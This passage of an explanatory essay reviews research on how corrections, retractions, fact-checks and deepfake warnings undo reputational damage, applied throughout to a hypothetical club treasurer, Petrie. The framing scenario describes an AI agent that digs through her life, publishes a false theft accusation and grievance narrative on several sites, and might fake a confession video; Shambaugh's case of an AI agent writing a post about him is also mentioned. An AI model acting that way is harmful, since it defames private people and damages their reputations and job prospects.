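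The early warning worked least well, though it should have worked best if the first thing people meet always wins. Compared with the control group, participants misjudged 5.7 per cent fewer headlines when they saw the tags beforehand, 8.6 per cent fewer when they saw them alongside the headlines, and 25.3 per cent fewer when they saw them afterwards.

The likely reason is that a tag shown afterwards works as feedback. Participants have already judged the headline when they learn whether they were right, and people tend to remember being told they were wrong, particularly if they had been confident. Someone who sees "false" first has no answer to correct and little reason to think about the headline. A week later, they may find the headline vaguely familiar but have forgotten the tag.

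A later study also found that correcting misinformation afterwards worked better than warning people beforehand, but the gap was much smaller. In *Investigating the Role of Source and Source Trust in Prebunks and Debunks of Misinformation*, Bruns, Dessart and colleagues (2024) showed 5,228 people in Germany, Greece, Ireland and Poland misinformation about climate change or Covid-19. Both approaches helped, and correction was slightly more effective. The warning described misleading techniques in general, so the study did not repeat the headline experiment. A treasurer who expects an attack also has other reasons to consider warning people beforehand, known as inoculation.

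The finding suggests that Petrie's reply can still work if readers formed a view before they saw it, and having formed one may even help them remember the reply. But every participant in this experiment saw the tag a moment after the headline, on the same screen. The tags were also about the accuracy of headlines, not anyone's character. The results don't show that a correction keeps this advantage when it arrives two days later on another website.

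### How far behind corrections run

Outside the laboratory, the two accounts rarely reach the same audience. The best-known evidence is *The Spread of True and False News Online* (Vosoughi, Roy and Aral, 2018), which traced about 126,000 stories shared by some three million people on Twitter between 2006 and 2017. Fact-checking organisations had ruled on each story. False stories were 70 per cent more likely to be reshared than true ones, and true stories took about six times as long to reach 1,500 people. Bots spread both at about the same rate, so the difference came from human choices. The false stories also tended to be more novel.

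The sixfold figure does not measure how far a correction lags behind a lie, though people often cite it that way. The true stories in the study were unrelated news, and hardly any were rebuttals of the false ones. Juul and Ugander (2021), in *Comparing Information Diffusion Mechanisms by Matching on Cascade Size*, also found that true and false stories of the same eventual size spread in nearly the same pattern. Falsehoods seem to be somewhat more infectious but otherwise spread like true stories. Fact-checkers also rule on a story only after it has drawn a fair amount of attention, so the data exclude nearly everything written about private individuals such as a club treasurer.

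Community Notes, the system on X (formerly Twitter) that shows user-written corrections underneath posts, gives a more direct measure. Everyone who sees a post after its note appears can see both. In *Community Notes Reduce Engagement With and Diffusion of False Information Online*, Slaughter, Peytavin and colleagues (2025) followed about 40,000 posts for which someone had proposed a note. They compared posts that displayed a note with a weighted mix of similar posts that did not. Once a note appeared, reposts fell by about 46 per cent and views by about 14 per cent. But over the whole life of the post, the note reduced reposts by only 11 or 12 per cent and views by about 6 per cent.

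Those figures differ because notes arrive late. If a note nearly halves the reposts that come after it but cuts the total by only about an eighth, then only around a quarter of the reposts were still to come when it appeared. This estimate is rough because it applies averages over many posts to a single post. Still, even on these posts, which did receive a note, about three-quarters of the sharing seems to have happened before readers could see it.

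The Digital Democracy Institute of the Americas (2025) examined 1.76 million Community Notes written on X between January 2021 and March 2025 and found that more than 90 per cent never became visible to ordinary users. The average wait for those that did fell from over 100 days in 2022 to 14 days in 2025. A few very slow notes can raise the average, so a typical published note probably appears much sooner. In 2025 X began letting AI systems draft notes, which should reduce the time spent writing them, although human raters still decide which notes appear.

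#### Notes about people nobody has heard of

None of these figures separates posts about private individuals from the rest, so they don't give a rate for people like Petrie, but the way the system works suggests that it is very low. X displays a note only after enough contributors have rated it helpful, including contributors who usually disagree with each other. A post about a celebrity will have thousands of potential raters within the hour, while a post about a rowing club that forty people see may not reach a single contributor.

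A willing contributor would also have trouble checking the claim. Steven Grove, the gun shop owner, was caught up in a national story that reporters were already investigating, and they could name the real agent. But only Petrie can publish the bank statement that proves she is innocent, and no note could establish whether she refused the refund out of insecurity. Notes also exist only on the platform, while the AI agent's page is on a website where nobody can attach one.

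### Bad judgement or a missing reply

It is possible to put rough numbers on the two explanations. If c is coverage and r is residual influence, the share of the damage left across the whole audience is

(1 − c) + c × r

The first term is the damage among people who never saw the correction, and the second is the damage that remains among people who did. The dog-kicking experiment suggests that r is about 0.2, although that was measured within minutes. The Community Notes figures suggest that c is about 0.25, if reposts are a fair guide to readers, and most private individuals would probably reach a smaller share. The damage left is 0.75 + 0.05, or 80 per cent, nearly all of it among people who never saw the correction.

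Changing the assumptions about judgement makes little difference. If reading the attack first doubled the residual influence to 0.4, the damage left would rise only from 80 to 85 per cent, whereas doubling coverage to 0.5 would reduce it to 60 per cent. On this evidence, most of the first account's apparent advantage in a scattered audience comes from people not seeing the second. The order experiments support this, because among people who see both accounts, the effect of order is moderate and often favours the later one.

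The balance is different for the dozen people who matter most to Petrie now. She can make sure that every member of the club committee reads the invoice, which takes c to 1, so any remaining damage depends entirely on their memory and judgement. Her next employer falls between the committee and the strangers. He will see both accounts only if the search engine puts them on the same page, and even then he may not scroll down far enough.

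## Withdrawn accusations and how people judge the accused

The estimate that a fifth of the damage remains after a correction came from one experiment, about a man accused of kicking his dog. Psychologists have run dozens of experiments on withdrawn claims, but most are about events such as fires and polluted rivers. Those about people have produced conflicting results on whether any damage remains.

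### The warehouse fire

Johnson and Seifert published the standard experiment, which uses a story about a warehouse fire, in 1994. Connor Desai and Reimers (2018) repeated it online with the same story in *Comparing the use of open and closed questions for Web-based measures*. Participants read 15 short messages, one at a time, and could not go back. The sixth message implies that somebody had carelessly stored oil paint and gas cylinders. For some participants, the thirteenth message withdraws this by saying there were no such materials in the warehouse, while for others it only reports that the injured firefighters have left hospital.

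Participants then answer indirect questions, such as what could have caused the explosions. Trained coders count how many answers blame the paint or the gas. A vaguer answer, such as that the shop held a lot of flammable things, is not counted. The last questions check whether participants noticed the correction.

Johnson and Seifert found the continued influence effect even among people who showed they remembered the correction. In Connor Desai and Reimers's online version, with 78 Americans, the correction greatly reduced how many answers blamed the paint or the gas. It is unclear how much influence remained, because they did not include a group that never read about the paint.

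One explanation is that readers build an account of the event in which each thing causes the next. Without the paint, the explosions have no cause, which readers find uncomfortable, so they keep a complete but wrong account over a correct one with a gap. *How Stories in Memory Perpetuate the Continued Influence of False Information* (2020) supports this explanation but reports a weaker effect for stories that end badly, presumably because people try harder to understand bad outcomes accurately.

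The other explanation is that the claim and the correction both stay in memory, but the claim comes to mind automatically, while recalling the correction takes effort.

The two explanations suggest different problems for Petrie. Her invoice shows where the £4,000 went, so it fills the gap that a bare denial would leave. But a reader may also have used the theft to explain why she left the charity before an audit and why she was so strict about a refund. Those facts now need another explanation, and the agent's page supplies one, her insecurity. If recall is the problem, a member who later hears her name will think of missing money and have to make an effort to remember the boat.

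#### A test of the two explanations

In *The continued influence effect and situation models*, Schaper and Bayen (2026) asked 435 people in the UK, aged 18 to 32, to read a news report about a waterworks that had stopped taking water from a river full of dead fish. In the report, one man says that a pharmaceutical company dumped toxic waste. Another later says that there is no evidence of this and that the company's factory complied with all standards.

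Half the participants learned before each statement whether the speaker was a journalist with a good record or a blogger with a bad one. The other half learned this only after reading the statement and answering nine questions about what they thought was going on. About 45 minutes later, everyone rated how much they agreed with six statements blaming the company.

When participants had information about the speakers early, a credible accuser made the blame more persistent, and a credible corrector reduced it by about the same amount. Late information made no detectable difference, although everyone had it long before the final ratings. If the effect arose only when people tried to recall what they had read, the late information should still have helped. The results suggest instead that readers fit a claim into their account of events as they read it and do not revise that account when they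 learn something new about the source. Recall may still play some part, since the corrector's credibility also affected the final ratings in a way that the nine questions did not capture.

People who began with Shambaugh's account already knew that an AI agent had written the post about him. The result suggests that people who learned this only after reading the post may have discounted it much less.

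### How much usually survives

Two meta-analyses, which pool the results of many experiments, differ widely on how much of a false claim's effect remains after a correction. Walter and Tukachinsky (2019), in *A meta-analytic examination of the continued influence of misinformation*, combined 32 studies with 6,527 participants and found that, on average, corrections did not quite remove the effect. The remaining correlation was 0.05, or a d of about 0.1, and only just reached statistical significance. *Debunking*, which covered 6,878 participants, put the remaining effect at a d of 0.75 to 1.06, roughly eight to ten times as large. The false claims in *Debunking* initially had effects of 2.41 to 3.08, so between a quarter and a little under half of the effect remained.

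The gap between the two averages is so wide that it is hard to use either as a general rate. Simmons (2025), in *Meaningless Means #4*, argues that nobody should take such averages at face value, partly because meta-analyses almost always include badly designed studies. Even if every study were sound, an average across studies of fires, health claims and politics would be a poor guide to how people judge a club treasurer after an accusation is withdrawn.

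The conditions that weakened corrections are probably more useful. Walter and Tukachinsky found that corrections worked less well when people had already encountered the claim several times, when time had passed between the claim and the correction, and when the claim came from a credible source. The first two conditions work against Petrie, because an AI agent can post the same accusation on ten sites as easily as on one, and her reply took two days. Source credibility may help her, since few readers will have reason to trust the site.

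*Debunking* adds that false claims persisted more when people had come up with their own reasons for believing them. The agent's remark about the audit encourages readers to supply such reasons, so the resulting suspicion rests partly on their own reasoning.

### Accusations against people

Thorson's experiments with fictional politicians are the best-known evidence that withdrawn accusations do lasting harm. Thorson calls these effects belief echoes and describes two kinds in the dissertation behind the published paper. An affective echo occurs, largely outside awareness, when bad news changes people's feelings more than the correction changes them back. A cognitive echo occurs through deliberate reasoning, when people accept that the claim is false but conclude that other bad things about the politician are more likely to be true.

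Cognitive echoes could be a particular problem for the target of a researched attack, because the page will usually contain other damaging material. A committee member who accepts the invoice might still think that people don't invent a theft about just anyone, and then look harder at the audit.

Ecker and Rodricks (2020), in *Do False Allegations Persist?*, reached nearly the opposite conclusion. Participants read examples of the behaviour of a student they did not know, most of them mundane, such as playing social tennis. Some participants also read that he had slapped his girlfriend during an argument, and some of these later read a retraction. Among those who read the retraction, the accusation affected neither ratings of his character nor predictions of his behaviour.

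In two of the three experiments by Mickelberg and colleagues, about a fifth of the damage to John's likability remained after the retraction. The story about an affair lowered his score by 0.74 when it stood and by 0.15 after it was retracted. The dog-kicking story did about twice as much damage to begin with, and only its remaining damage was large enough to detect. The chestnut tree accusation lowered his score by 0.69, but after the retraction he scored very slightly higher than in the control group, a difference that could easily be chance. When the researchers pooled all three experiments, they estimated a small remaining harm but could not rule out that there was none.

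#### Twenty-seven candidates

The largest of these studies found clear and lasting harm. Cohen, Halewicz and colleagues (2024), in *Continued influence of false accusations in forming impressions of political candidates*, analysed data from 437 Americans in one experiment and 517 in another. Each participant judged 27 invented candidates, reading a short biography of each and then two mock social media posts.

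For a third of the candidates, the first post contained an accusation, such as bribery or sexual harassment, and the second refuted it. The refutation appeared under the blurred logo of a reputable news outlet and explained the misunderstanding or lie behind the accusation. For another third, the accusation was not refuted. The remaining candidates had two harmless posts. Different participants saw different versions of the same candidate, so no candidate's face or biography could explain the results.

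Immediately after the posts, participants rated candidates with a refuted accusation lower than candidates nobody had accused (d = 0.56 in the first experiment and 0.50 in the second). After 20 to 30 minutes, the difference was 0.27 in both experiments. Two days later, it was still 0.27 among the 402 participants in the second experiment who gave usable ratings.

Although the effect of the refuted accusations fell from about 0.5 to 0.27, accusations that nobody had refuted lost even more of their effect over the same period. Immediately after the posts, refuted accusations did about a quarter as much damage as those that stood, and at both later points they did about two-fifths as much. The refutations therefore seem to have faded somewhat faster than the accusations. Two-fifths is twice the share that remained in the dog-kicking experiment, where participants gave their ratings within minutes.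 However, participants had 27 candidates to keep apart, and much of the fading may reflect confusion about who had done what.

Forgetting the refutation does not seem to explain the harm. Cohen and colleagues tested this by showing participants four possible posts about each candidate and asking which two they had seen. When they counted only the candidates for whom a participant got all four right, the difference was still between 0.30 and 0.41. This analysis excluded many participants, including more than half of those in the second experiment. When participants chose which of two candidates to vote for, the effect among those who remembered everything was reliable in the first experiment but not in the second, where only 49 people had enough usable answers.

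Memory may matter more over longer periods. After two days, participants recognised accusations better than harmless posts on the same topics (d = 0.37), but refutations had no such advantage. If that difference keeps growing, a reader might remember after a year that someone was accused of something involving money, but not how it turned out. None of these experiments lasted long enough to test this.

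The immediate effect was larger among younger people, people who said they relied on intuition, and people who knew less about how digital media work. Political party made no difference. All the correlations were weak, so they would do little to help Petrie guess which committee member will hold the story against her.

### Why the results conflict

Researchers have proposed that a withdrawn accusation still affects readers' judgments when it fits something they already believe or have just read, and that the effect also depends on when they rate the accused. The studies differ on both points.

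| Person accused | What the accusation could fit | When people rated the person | Harm left after the correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Politician (Thorson) | Dislike of the other party | Once, at the end | Yes |
| Hospital patient (Mickelberg and colleagues, earlier study) | Prejudice about mental illness | Once, at the end | Yes |
| Student (Ecker and Rodricks) | In one version, a stereotype about his background | Once, at the end | None detected on direct ratings |
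| "John" (Mickelberg and colleagues, four earlier experiments) | One added detail about him | Repeatedly | None detected |
| "John" (Mickelberg and colleagues, 2025) | One added detail about him | Once, at the end | Detected in one experiment of three |
| 27 politicians (Cohen and colleagues) | Possibly a low opinion of politicians | Immediately, then again later | Yes |

The accused person's group membership fits the results fairly well, but two findings count against it as an explanation. Withdrawn claims harmed politicians and a patient with a mistaken psychiatric diagnosis, but mostly did not harm men about whom readers knew nothing in particular. However, when Ecker and Rodricks tested the explanation by giving the student a name that implied a cultural background stereotypically associated with domestic violence, the retraction still worked completely. And in the experiments by Cohen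 and colleagues, readers had few cues to the candidates' party, yet the effect was robust.

The role of party is also less clear in Thorson's work than later summaries suggest. Mickelberg and colleagues report an effect only for politicians of the opposing party. But according to Thorson's dissertation, affective echoes arise across party lines, and only cognitive ones are more likely when the claim reinforces existing political views. Cohen and colleagues describe a narrower limit, saying the effect may disappear when people deliberate first and are also judging a candidate of their own party. An accusation of bribery might seem plausible whatever the politician's party because everyone distrusts politicians as a class, but an explanation this flexible is hard to test.

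A surrounding story might have the same effect as a stereotype. Mickelberg and colleagues tried to create such a story by adding a detail to each accusation: John and his wife had met a marriage therapist, they had taken the dog to the vet with a head injury, or John was enjoying his new view of the river. Only the dog story left a detectable effect.

However, the researchers chose details that would not suggest the misdeed by themselves, because otherwise the control group would have become suspicious too. An agent writing a grievance narrative can instead search through years of someone's life for details that do look bad by themselves. These experiments therefore provide little evidence about how a well-constructed story would affect a correction.

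The timing of the rating explains even less. Ecker and Rodricks collected ratings only at the end, when an early accusation should have the most influence, and detected no harm on direct ratings. Cohen and colleagues first collected them right after the refutation, which should favour it, yet found the largest effect of all.

#### Comparing people and comparing groups

Much of the conflict comes from differences in how well the experiments could detect small effects. The experiments on John compared separate groups and were small enough to miss a true effect of 0.2 about seven times in ten. In the experiments by Cohen and colleagues, each participant rated all three kinds of candidate. This largely cancelled out differences in how generously people rate, so the experiments could detect much smaller effects. If a retraction always left about a fifth of the damage, it would not be surprising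 for one in three experiments like those on John to detect it.

The two designs also differed in the comparisons and information they gave participants. Participants judging John had no one to compare him with, while those judging the candidates saw some people with a refuted accusation and others with none. The accusation against John was one of 27 statements, nearly all of them harmless. Candidates had only a biography and two posts each, so an accusation and its refutation made up most of what participants knew about them. Cohen and colleagues suggest that following so many candidates may also have left participants with less attention for revising their impressions.

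#### Which experiment is closest to Petrie

The effect of a withdrawn accusation depends on who is reading. The committee members have known Petrie for years, and the accusation is a small part of what they know about her. They are judging her alone, and people don't dislike treasurers as a group. She resembles John in these respects, so the committee's reaction should probably be closer to the fifth that remained after the dog-kicking story, or to nothing.

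To an employer who has never met her, she looks more like one of the 27 candidates. He knows only her application and what he finds online, and he is comparing her with people nobody has accused. Two-fifths is a reasonable guess for such a reader, if he sees the refutation at all. The agent also chose the story's details to support each other, so the accusation has a better fit than any in these experiments. That could push the share higher, but nobody has measured by how much.

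In these experiments, the researchers also withdrew the only serious accusation they had made. Once readers learned that John had not kicked his dog, they had nothing else about him to explain. Petrie can withdraw one accusation out of three, and Thorson's work on cognitive echoes suggests that the withdrawn accusation might still add weight to the other two. None of these researchers tested this, though an experiment could easily do so by giving readers several accusations and refuting only the main one.

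### What people don't report

All the ratings so far rely on people saying what they think. Someone who has just read a retraction knows that a fair-minded person shouldn't hold the accusation against John, and may answer accordingly even if they still think less of him. Ecker and Rodricks found tentative evidence of this. The retracted accusation had no effect on direct ratings of the student, but it seemed to affect how participants rated his face.

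Other experiments measure spontaneous reactions instead of asking for opinions. *Can We Undo Our First Impressions?*, an article from the Society for Personality and Social Psychology, describes work in which participants' reactions to photographs of people still matched their first impressions after they had stopped believing those impressions. These reactions don't necessarily affect anything important. A person can feel a moment's unease about Petrie and still vote to keep her as treasurer, so researchers have to look at what people do to find out whether the unease matters.

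Cohen and colleagues asked participants to vote. Candidates with refuted accusations did worse than candidates nobody had accused, in both experiments and at both delays (d = 0.22 to 0.26). This disadvantage is small in practice. In an early pilot, candidates with refuted accusations won 46.7 per cent of contests against unaccused candidates, compared with 50 per cent in an even split.

A small disadvantage can matter more when many people are competing. Suppose a refuted accusation lowers an employer's opinion of Petrie by a quarter of a standard deviation, and she is otherwise as likely to get the job as anyone else. Against one rival, her chance falls from 50 per cent to about 43. Against nine, it falls from 10 per cent to a little under 7, a loss of about a third. A candidate usually has to stand out to get a sought-after job, so even a slight penalty removes a fair share of the cases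 in which she would have come first.

### Employers and the acquitted man

In the classic study of such decisions, *Two Studies of Legal Stigma* (1962), the sociologists Schwartz and Skolnick showed a job applicant's file to 100 employers. The file described a 32-year-old single man who had worked as a kitchen helper and handyman and was looking for unskilled hotel work. There were four versions, and 25 employers saw each one.

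When the file mentioned no criminal record, nine of the 25 employers were interested in the man. When it said he had been convicted of assault, only one was. When it said he had been tried for assault and acquitted, three were interested. Six were interested when the file reporting the acquittal also included a letter from the judge confirming the verdict and reminding the reader of the presumption of innocence.

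On these figures, an accusation that ended in acquittal eliminated two-thirds of the applicant's opportunities, and the judge's letter restored half of what he had lost. Few private individuals could hope for a better correction, since it came from the highest authority on the question, addressed the accusation directly and reached every employer who saw the accusation. But with only 25 employers in each group, the differences between three and six and between six and nine could easily be chance. The results fall in the expected order, but the groups are too small to establish how much a letter helps.

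Schwartz and Skolnick's second study gives some reason for optimism, though mainly for people with more standing than a kitchen helper. Of the 58 doctors they interviewed who had been sued for malpractice by patients, 52 reported no harm to their practice, and five of the other six, all specialists, said that it had improved. People are not always good at judging their own reputations, as these doctors were doing. But the doctors also had patients who already knew them and colleagues who could keep sending them new ones. Petrie has a similar advantage at the rowing club, where people can weigh the accusation against years of seeing her do the accounts, but not with an employer who is reading her name for the first time.

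#### Arrests without a conviction

A later study of real hiring involved more employers and a less serious accusation. Uggen and colleagues, in the study of minor arrests mentioned earlier, sent matched pairs of young Black and white men to apply for 300 entry-level jobs. One man in each pair reported an arrest for disorderly conduct that had not led to a conviction. Employers called back the men who reported an arrest about four percentage points less often than the others.

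This is far smaller than the 24-point gap between the acquitted man and the man without a record in 1962. The studies differ too much in time, place and accusation for the comparison to mean much, but a trial for assault is clearly more serious than an arrest for disorderly conduct. Employers also told Uggen's team that they considered how serious an incident was and how long ago it happened, and many believed strongly in the presumption of innocence. An employer might be equally fair to Petrie, but being linked to missing money is damaging for someone applying for payroll work, whereas disorderly conduct has little bearing on how well someone can stack shelves.

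An employer who avoids people with dropped charges may believe that some of them were guilty, since failure to convict does not prove innocence. In that respect, the men in both studies were worse off than Petrie, whose invoice shows that no theft took place. Exonerated people are a closer comparison to Petrie, because somebody has usually established that the accusation against them was wrong.

#### People whose innocence has been established

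Employers seem to penalise exonerated people too. Kukucka, Applegarth and Mello (2020), in *Do exonerees face employment discrimination similar to actual offenders?*, asked experienced hiring professionals to assess a job application. They offered an exoneree a lower wage than an otherwise identical applicant without a conviction, and wanted to contact more of his references. The landlords who answered exonerees less often, even after an explanation about DNA evidence, behaved similarly. Both groups may have been reacting to the years in prison as well as to the original accusation, since a landlord might accept that a man is innocent and still wonder how prison has affected him.

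Petrie has no years in prison to explain, and the accusation against her was made on a website. In other ways, an official record is better for the accused than a web page. A court file normally shows the charge and the outcome together, so an employer who learns of the arrest also learns that it did not lead to a conviction. The agent's page contains only the accusation, and Petrie's reply is published elsewhere. A court can also clear someone in a way that employers recognise, but no court has considered the accusation about the rowing club's £4,000. Nobody seems to have run an experiment in which employers receive similar applications and find either nothing online about the applicant, an accusation, or an accusation with a convincing reply.

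The form of the original evidence may also affect how fully people accept that someone is innocent. *Just as I Expected*, a study of how people perceive police interrogations, reviews research on attitudes to exonerees. People want more distance from exonerees than from people in general, and more still from exonerees who falsely confessed. In one experiment, participants were more likely to think exonerees guilty if they had confessed than if an eyewitness or a jailhouse informant had wrongly implicated them. Participants also saw those who had confessed as less competent and less warm. This may be because people hold someone who confessed partly responsible for the conviction. Petrie has not confessed to anything, but an AI-made video could make it look as if she had.

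## AI-made videos that viewers know are fake

A deepfake is AI-made or AI-altered video or audio that shows a person doing or saying something they did not. Suppose the agent posts a one-minute deepfake of Petrie telling a friend in the clubhouse that she took the £4,000, and the social media platform warns viewers before it plays that it is fake. A fake confession is no evidence of what she did, but in experiments, many people who believe such a warning are still influenced by the video.

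### A confession with a warning in front of it

Clark and Lewandowsky (2026), in *The continued influence of AI-generated deepfake videos despite transparency warnings*, tested whether deepfakes still influence viewers who have been warned that they are fake. In their first experiment, 175 Americans watched a one-minute video, apparently filmed in secret in a bar, of a fictional local government official called John Carter. Seventy-five of them saw a deepfake, made by swapping one actor's face for another's, in which Carter admits taking a bribe. They first read a warning that the video had been "identified and flagged as a deepfake". The other 100, the control group, read no warning and watched an undoctored performance in which the noise of a slot machine drowned out the incriminating words.

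Everyone then rated whether Carter was guilty of a crime, from −3 (definitely not) to +3 (definitely yes), with 0 labelled "impossible to say". The control group averaged −0.40 and the warned group 0.87, a large difference (d = 0.96). Warned participants also thought Carter less suitable for a public post (d = 1.02), and that judgement is closer to the one an employer would make about Petrie.

The second experiment, with 275 Americans, included people who saw the deepfake without any warning, so it also shows how much the warning helped. They rated Carter 2.14 on average, compared with 0.62 among people who read the warning and −0.29 in the control group. The warning therefore removed a little over three-fifths of the video's effect. A similar share of the accusations' effect remained after the accusations against the 27 invented candidates were refuted as remained here after the warning.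 The estimate is rough because each group had only 34 to 48 people.

The third experiment, with 223 people in Britain, used a milder accusation and newer technology. In the deepfake, an invented vegan influencer, Amelia Palmer, confesses to her followers that somebody saw her eating meat. An AI system generated the whole video after training on three minutes of the actor telling an unrelated story. This experiment had no control group, so it can't show what people would have believed about Palmer without a confession.

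| Experiment | Control group | Confession, no warning | Deepfake, specific warning | Warned viewers who thought it was fake |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1: bribe | −0.40 | Not tested | 0.87 | 0.87 |
| 2: bribe | −0.29 | 2.14 | 0.62 | 0.43 (after a specific or general warning) |
| 3: eating meat | None | 2.00 (real video) | 1.04 | 0.67 |

The results in the last column are the most surprising, because they include only participants who believed the warning. In the first experiment, 52 of the 75 warned participants said the video was a deepfake, yet they thought Carter was just as guilty as the whole group did. When explaining their answers, 28 of the 52 said he was guilty because of what the video contained.

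Some of these people may have only suspected that the video was fake. The category seems to include anyone who answered "maybe yes", and someone who is only fairly sure that a confession is fake has some reason to give it a little weight. The difference from the control group was also smaller in the second experiment (d = 0.44), and the margin of error ran from almost nothing to a large effect.

### Why viewers might still call Carter guilty

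Clark and Lewandowsky's main caveat is that Carter doesn't exist, so participants had to imagine both that he did and that somebody had faked a video of him. Some may have lost track of this and answered as they would about a film character, whom viewers call a murderer although they know that nobody died. The participants' written explanations show no sign of this confusion, but Clark and Lewandowsky say they cannot rule it out. Such confusion could account for a good part of the effect, since participants knew almost nothing about Carter apart from the video. Members of a rowing club would know that Petrie is real and that she either took the money or didn't.

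Participants also learned from the warning that the video was fake, but nobody told them that Carter had taken no bribe. They could accept the warning and still suspect that whoever faked the confession had picked him for a reason. Petrie's invoice would remove most of that suspicion. None of the experiments paired a warning with such a document, so their results probably understate what she could achieve by posting both.

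Many viewers also judged the video for themselves. Of the 52 people in the first experiment who thought the video was fake, 32 pointed to something in the video itself, such as a visual defect, and only 22 mentioned the warning. In the third experiment, 24 of 30 pointed to the video and 6 to the warning. Looking for defects is unreliable. *Deepfake detection with and without content warnings* (Lewis, Vu and colleagues, 2023) reports that when people in Britain were told that at least one of five clips of Tom Cruise was a deepfake, only 21.6 per cent picked out the fake and nothing else. AI video has improved since then. Someone who finds no defects in the clip of Petrie may decide that the label is wrong.

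#### Doubt that spreads to real videos

Some participants in the second experiment read only a general warning that deepfakes exist. This reduced Carter's guilt rating to 0.73, almost as far as the specific warning did, although it made people no more likely to think that this particular video was fake. It also reduced the rating for a real video of the confession from 2.18 to 1.49. Part of a warning's effect, then, is to make people less willing to rely on any video, including a real one. Clark and Lewandowsky advise against general warnings for this reason.

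Specific warnings can mislead people too. When the researchers put one on the real video, the guilt rating fell to 1.29, so a guilty person could benefit from claiming that a recording is fake. In a two-wave experiment co-authored by Marquart at the University of Copenhagen, calling a genuine video message misinformation or disinformation made it less credible, and the effect lasted three days.

The more often guilty people dismiss real recordings as deepfakes, the less believable that denial becomes from innocent people like the Pikesville principal.

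### A fake witness against someone off screen

A deepfake can target someone who doesn't appear in it. *Credibility attacks do not enhance the impact of deepfake warnings* (Spearing, Norgard and colleagues, 2026) used a deepfake of a witness. Each of its two experiments had 1,250 participants in Britain, far more than Clark and Lewandowsky's. Participants read a 399-word briefing about a hit-and-run crash that left a woman with fractured ribs and a head injury. The briefing included a comment from a local politician, Christian Whittaker, on the state of the roads. Most participants then watched what looked like a clip from a community podcast, in which a woman said she saw Whittaker at the wheel. The control group read only the briefing.

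Before watching the clip, half of the viewers read a warning that it had been flagged as a deepfake and was "likely to be false". The warning lowered guilt ratings, accounting for about 13 per cent of their variation in the first experiment and 6 per cent in the second, after excluding variation due to the other factor in each experiment. These figures convert to a d of about 0.76 and 0.5, a medium to large effect. But in both experiments, warned participants still thought Whittaker guiltier than the control group did.

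Spearing and colleagues were somewhat surprised by this, because retractions had worked well in experiments like those about John. They suggest that an accusation about a specific event is harder to disregard. If Whittaker wasn't driving the car, someone else was, and the story has a gap like the one in the warehouse fire.

#### Discrediting the witness

Spearing and colleagues also tried to strengthen the warning by making the witness less believable. Listeners often trust foreign accents less, so in the first experiment the witness had an Indian accent instead of a British one in half the clips. The Indian accent instead slightly raised Whittaker's guilt ratings. British participants may have noticed flaws in an AI voice more easily when the accent was familiar.

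In the second experiment, a voiceover introduced the witness either as a respected local doctor or as a publicity-seeking socialite with old fraud convictions. The convictions lowered Whittaker's guilt ratings by about 0.7 standard deviations, more than the warning did on average. But they also made the warning less effective. It lowered the ratings by about 0.7 when the witness was a doctor and by less than 0.3 when she had the convictions, presumably because people who already distrusted her had less belief to lose. Together, the warning and the convictions removed only about half of the video's effect.

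The witness's record shouldn't matter to someone who is sure the video is fake, because in that case she never accused anybody. Yet the reported statistics imply that her record still shifted guilt ratings by a d of about 0.45 among people who had read the warning. They seem to have treated the clip as weak testimony instead of disregarding it. The wording of the warning may have encouraged this, since "likely to be false" leaves some chance that the content is true.

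Petrie would be unwise to copy the tactic in any case. If the agent fakes a clip of another club member accusing her, digging up something discreditable about that member would harm another victim of the attack. Spearing and colleagues raise the same objection and say their results are not an argument for discrediting people.

### Fact-checks after the video

Both sets of experiments put the warning before the video. A real target usually has to respond afterwards, as Petrie did. Hameleers, van der Meer and colleagues tested this in *Radical Right-Wing Political Deepfakes Can Successfully Delegitimize Targeted Political Actors* (2026), using real politicians and more than 3,000 adults in the United States and the Netherlands. Petrova describes the design and results in *Deepfake videos degrade political reputations even when viewers realize they are fake* (2026). The American deepfake made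 Nancy Pelosi appear to sympathise with the people who stormed the U.S. Capitol. The Dutch one showed Sybrand Buma, a moderate Christian Democrat, giving an extreme anti-immigrant speech.

Viewers found the deepfakes much less believable than genuine videos, but still thought less of the politicians after watching them. Some participants read a point-by-point fact-check straight afterwards, which made them even less likely to believe the video but didn't improve their opinion of the politician. Another group read tips on spotting fabricated news before watching, but these had almost no effect.

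The harm had mostly faded by the final survey, five days after the first. But a politician's reputation may recover more easily than Petrie's. Most Americans had held an opinion of Pelosi for years and could return to it as the memory of the video faded. An employer who first learns of Petrie from a fake confession has no earlier opinion to return to. Participants had no earlier opinion of the 27 invented candidates either, and the reputations of those with refuted accusations had not fully recovered after two days.

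Both deepfakes were also crude by current standards. The researchers made them for a study run in 2021, with voice actors and some visible glitches. The speeches also contradicted what the two politicians were known for. A plausible clip of a treasurer admitting that she borrowed from the club's account might do longer-lasting harm, because more people would believe it at first.

#### Whether video is worse than text

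It isn't clear that any of this harm is specific to video. For *An Average Joe, a Laptop, and a Dream* (2025), a first-year undergraduate quickly made political deepfakes with tools anyone could find online. The invented scandals were meant to be plausible, and the targets included the Irish politicians Simon Harris and Mary Lou McDonald, according to PsyPost's *Homemade political deepfakes can fool voters*. The experiment compared video, audio and text among 443 participants. The deepfakes gave some people false memories of the scandals and in some cases cut voting intention by up to 20 per cent, but were not consistently more effective than text. Barari, Lucas and Munger, in *Political Deepfakes Are as Credible as Other Fake Media*, likewise found that people thought deepfakes about as credible as false text or audio.

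If that holds for private individuals, Petrie may be overestimating the threat from a video and underestimating the threat from a written page. But neither study compared video with text using a confession from someone the viewer knows. With a written page, the committee would only read that Petrie confessed, whereas with a deepfake they would hear a confession in what sounds like her voice.

In a follow-up with 300 people, the homemade deepfakes also had no measurable effect on beliefs or memories after the researchers told participants that the stories were invented. This result looks much better than those of the fact-checks on Pelosi and Buma, perhaps partly because the researchers measured different outcomes. The fact-checks also worked on belief and failed only on people's opinion of the politician. Debriefing also differs from fact-checking in its source, because every participant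 hears the people who made the video admit that they made it up. Few targets of an anonymous agent will get such a clear admission from whoever was responsible.

### People who know the target

The targets in all these experiments were invented people or politicians, whereas the club committee knows Petrie personally. Spearing and colleagues suggest that warnings may work better when a deepfake contradicts what viewers already know about a well-known person, and the same could be true of a treasurer well known within a club. But the videos of Pelosi and Buma did the most harm among people who had previously supported them, because those who disliked them already had a low opinion of them. Petrie's friends could therefore be the quickest to reject a fake confession, but their opinion could also fall the furthest if it made them doubt Petrie.

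No experiment has tested this with real acquaintances, and one would be hard to run ethically because researchers would have to fake a confession by a participant's colleague. They could approximate it by having participants work with a stranger for an hour, then showing them a labelled deepfake of that stranger.

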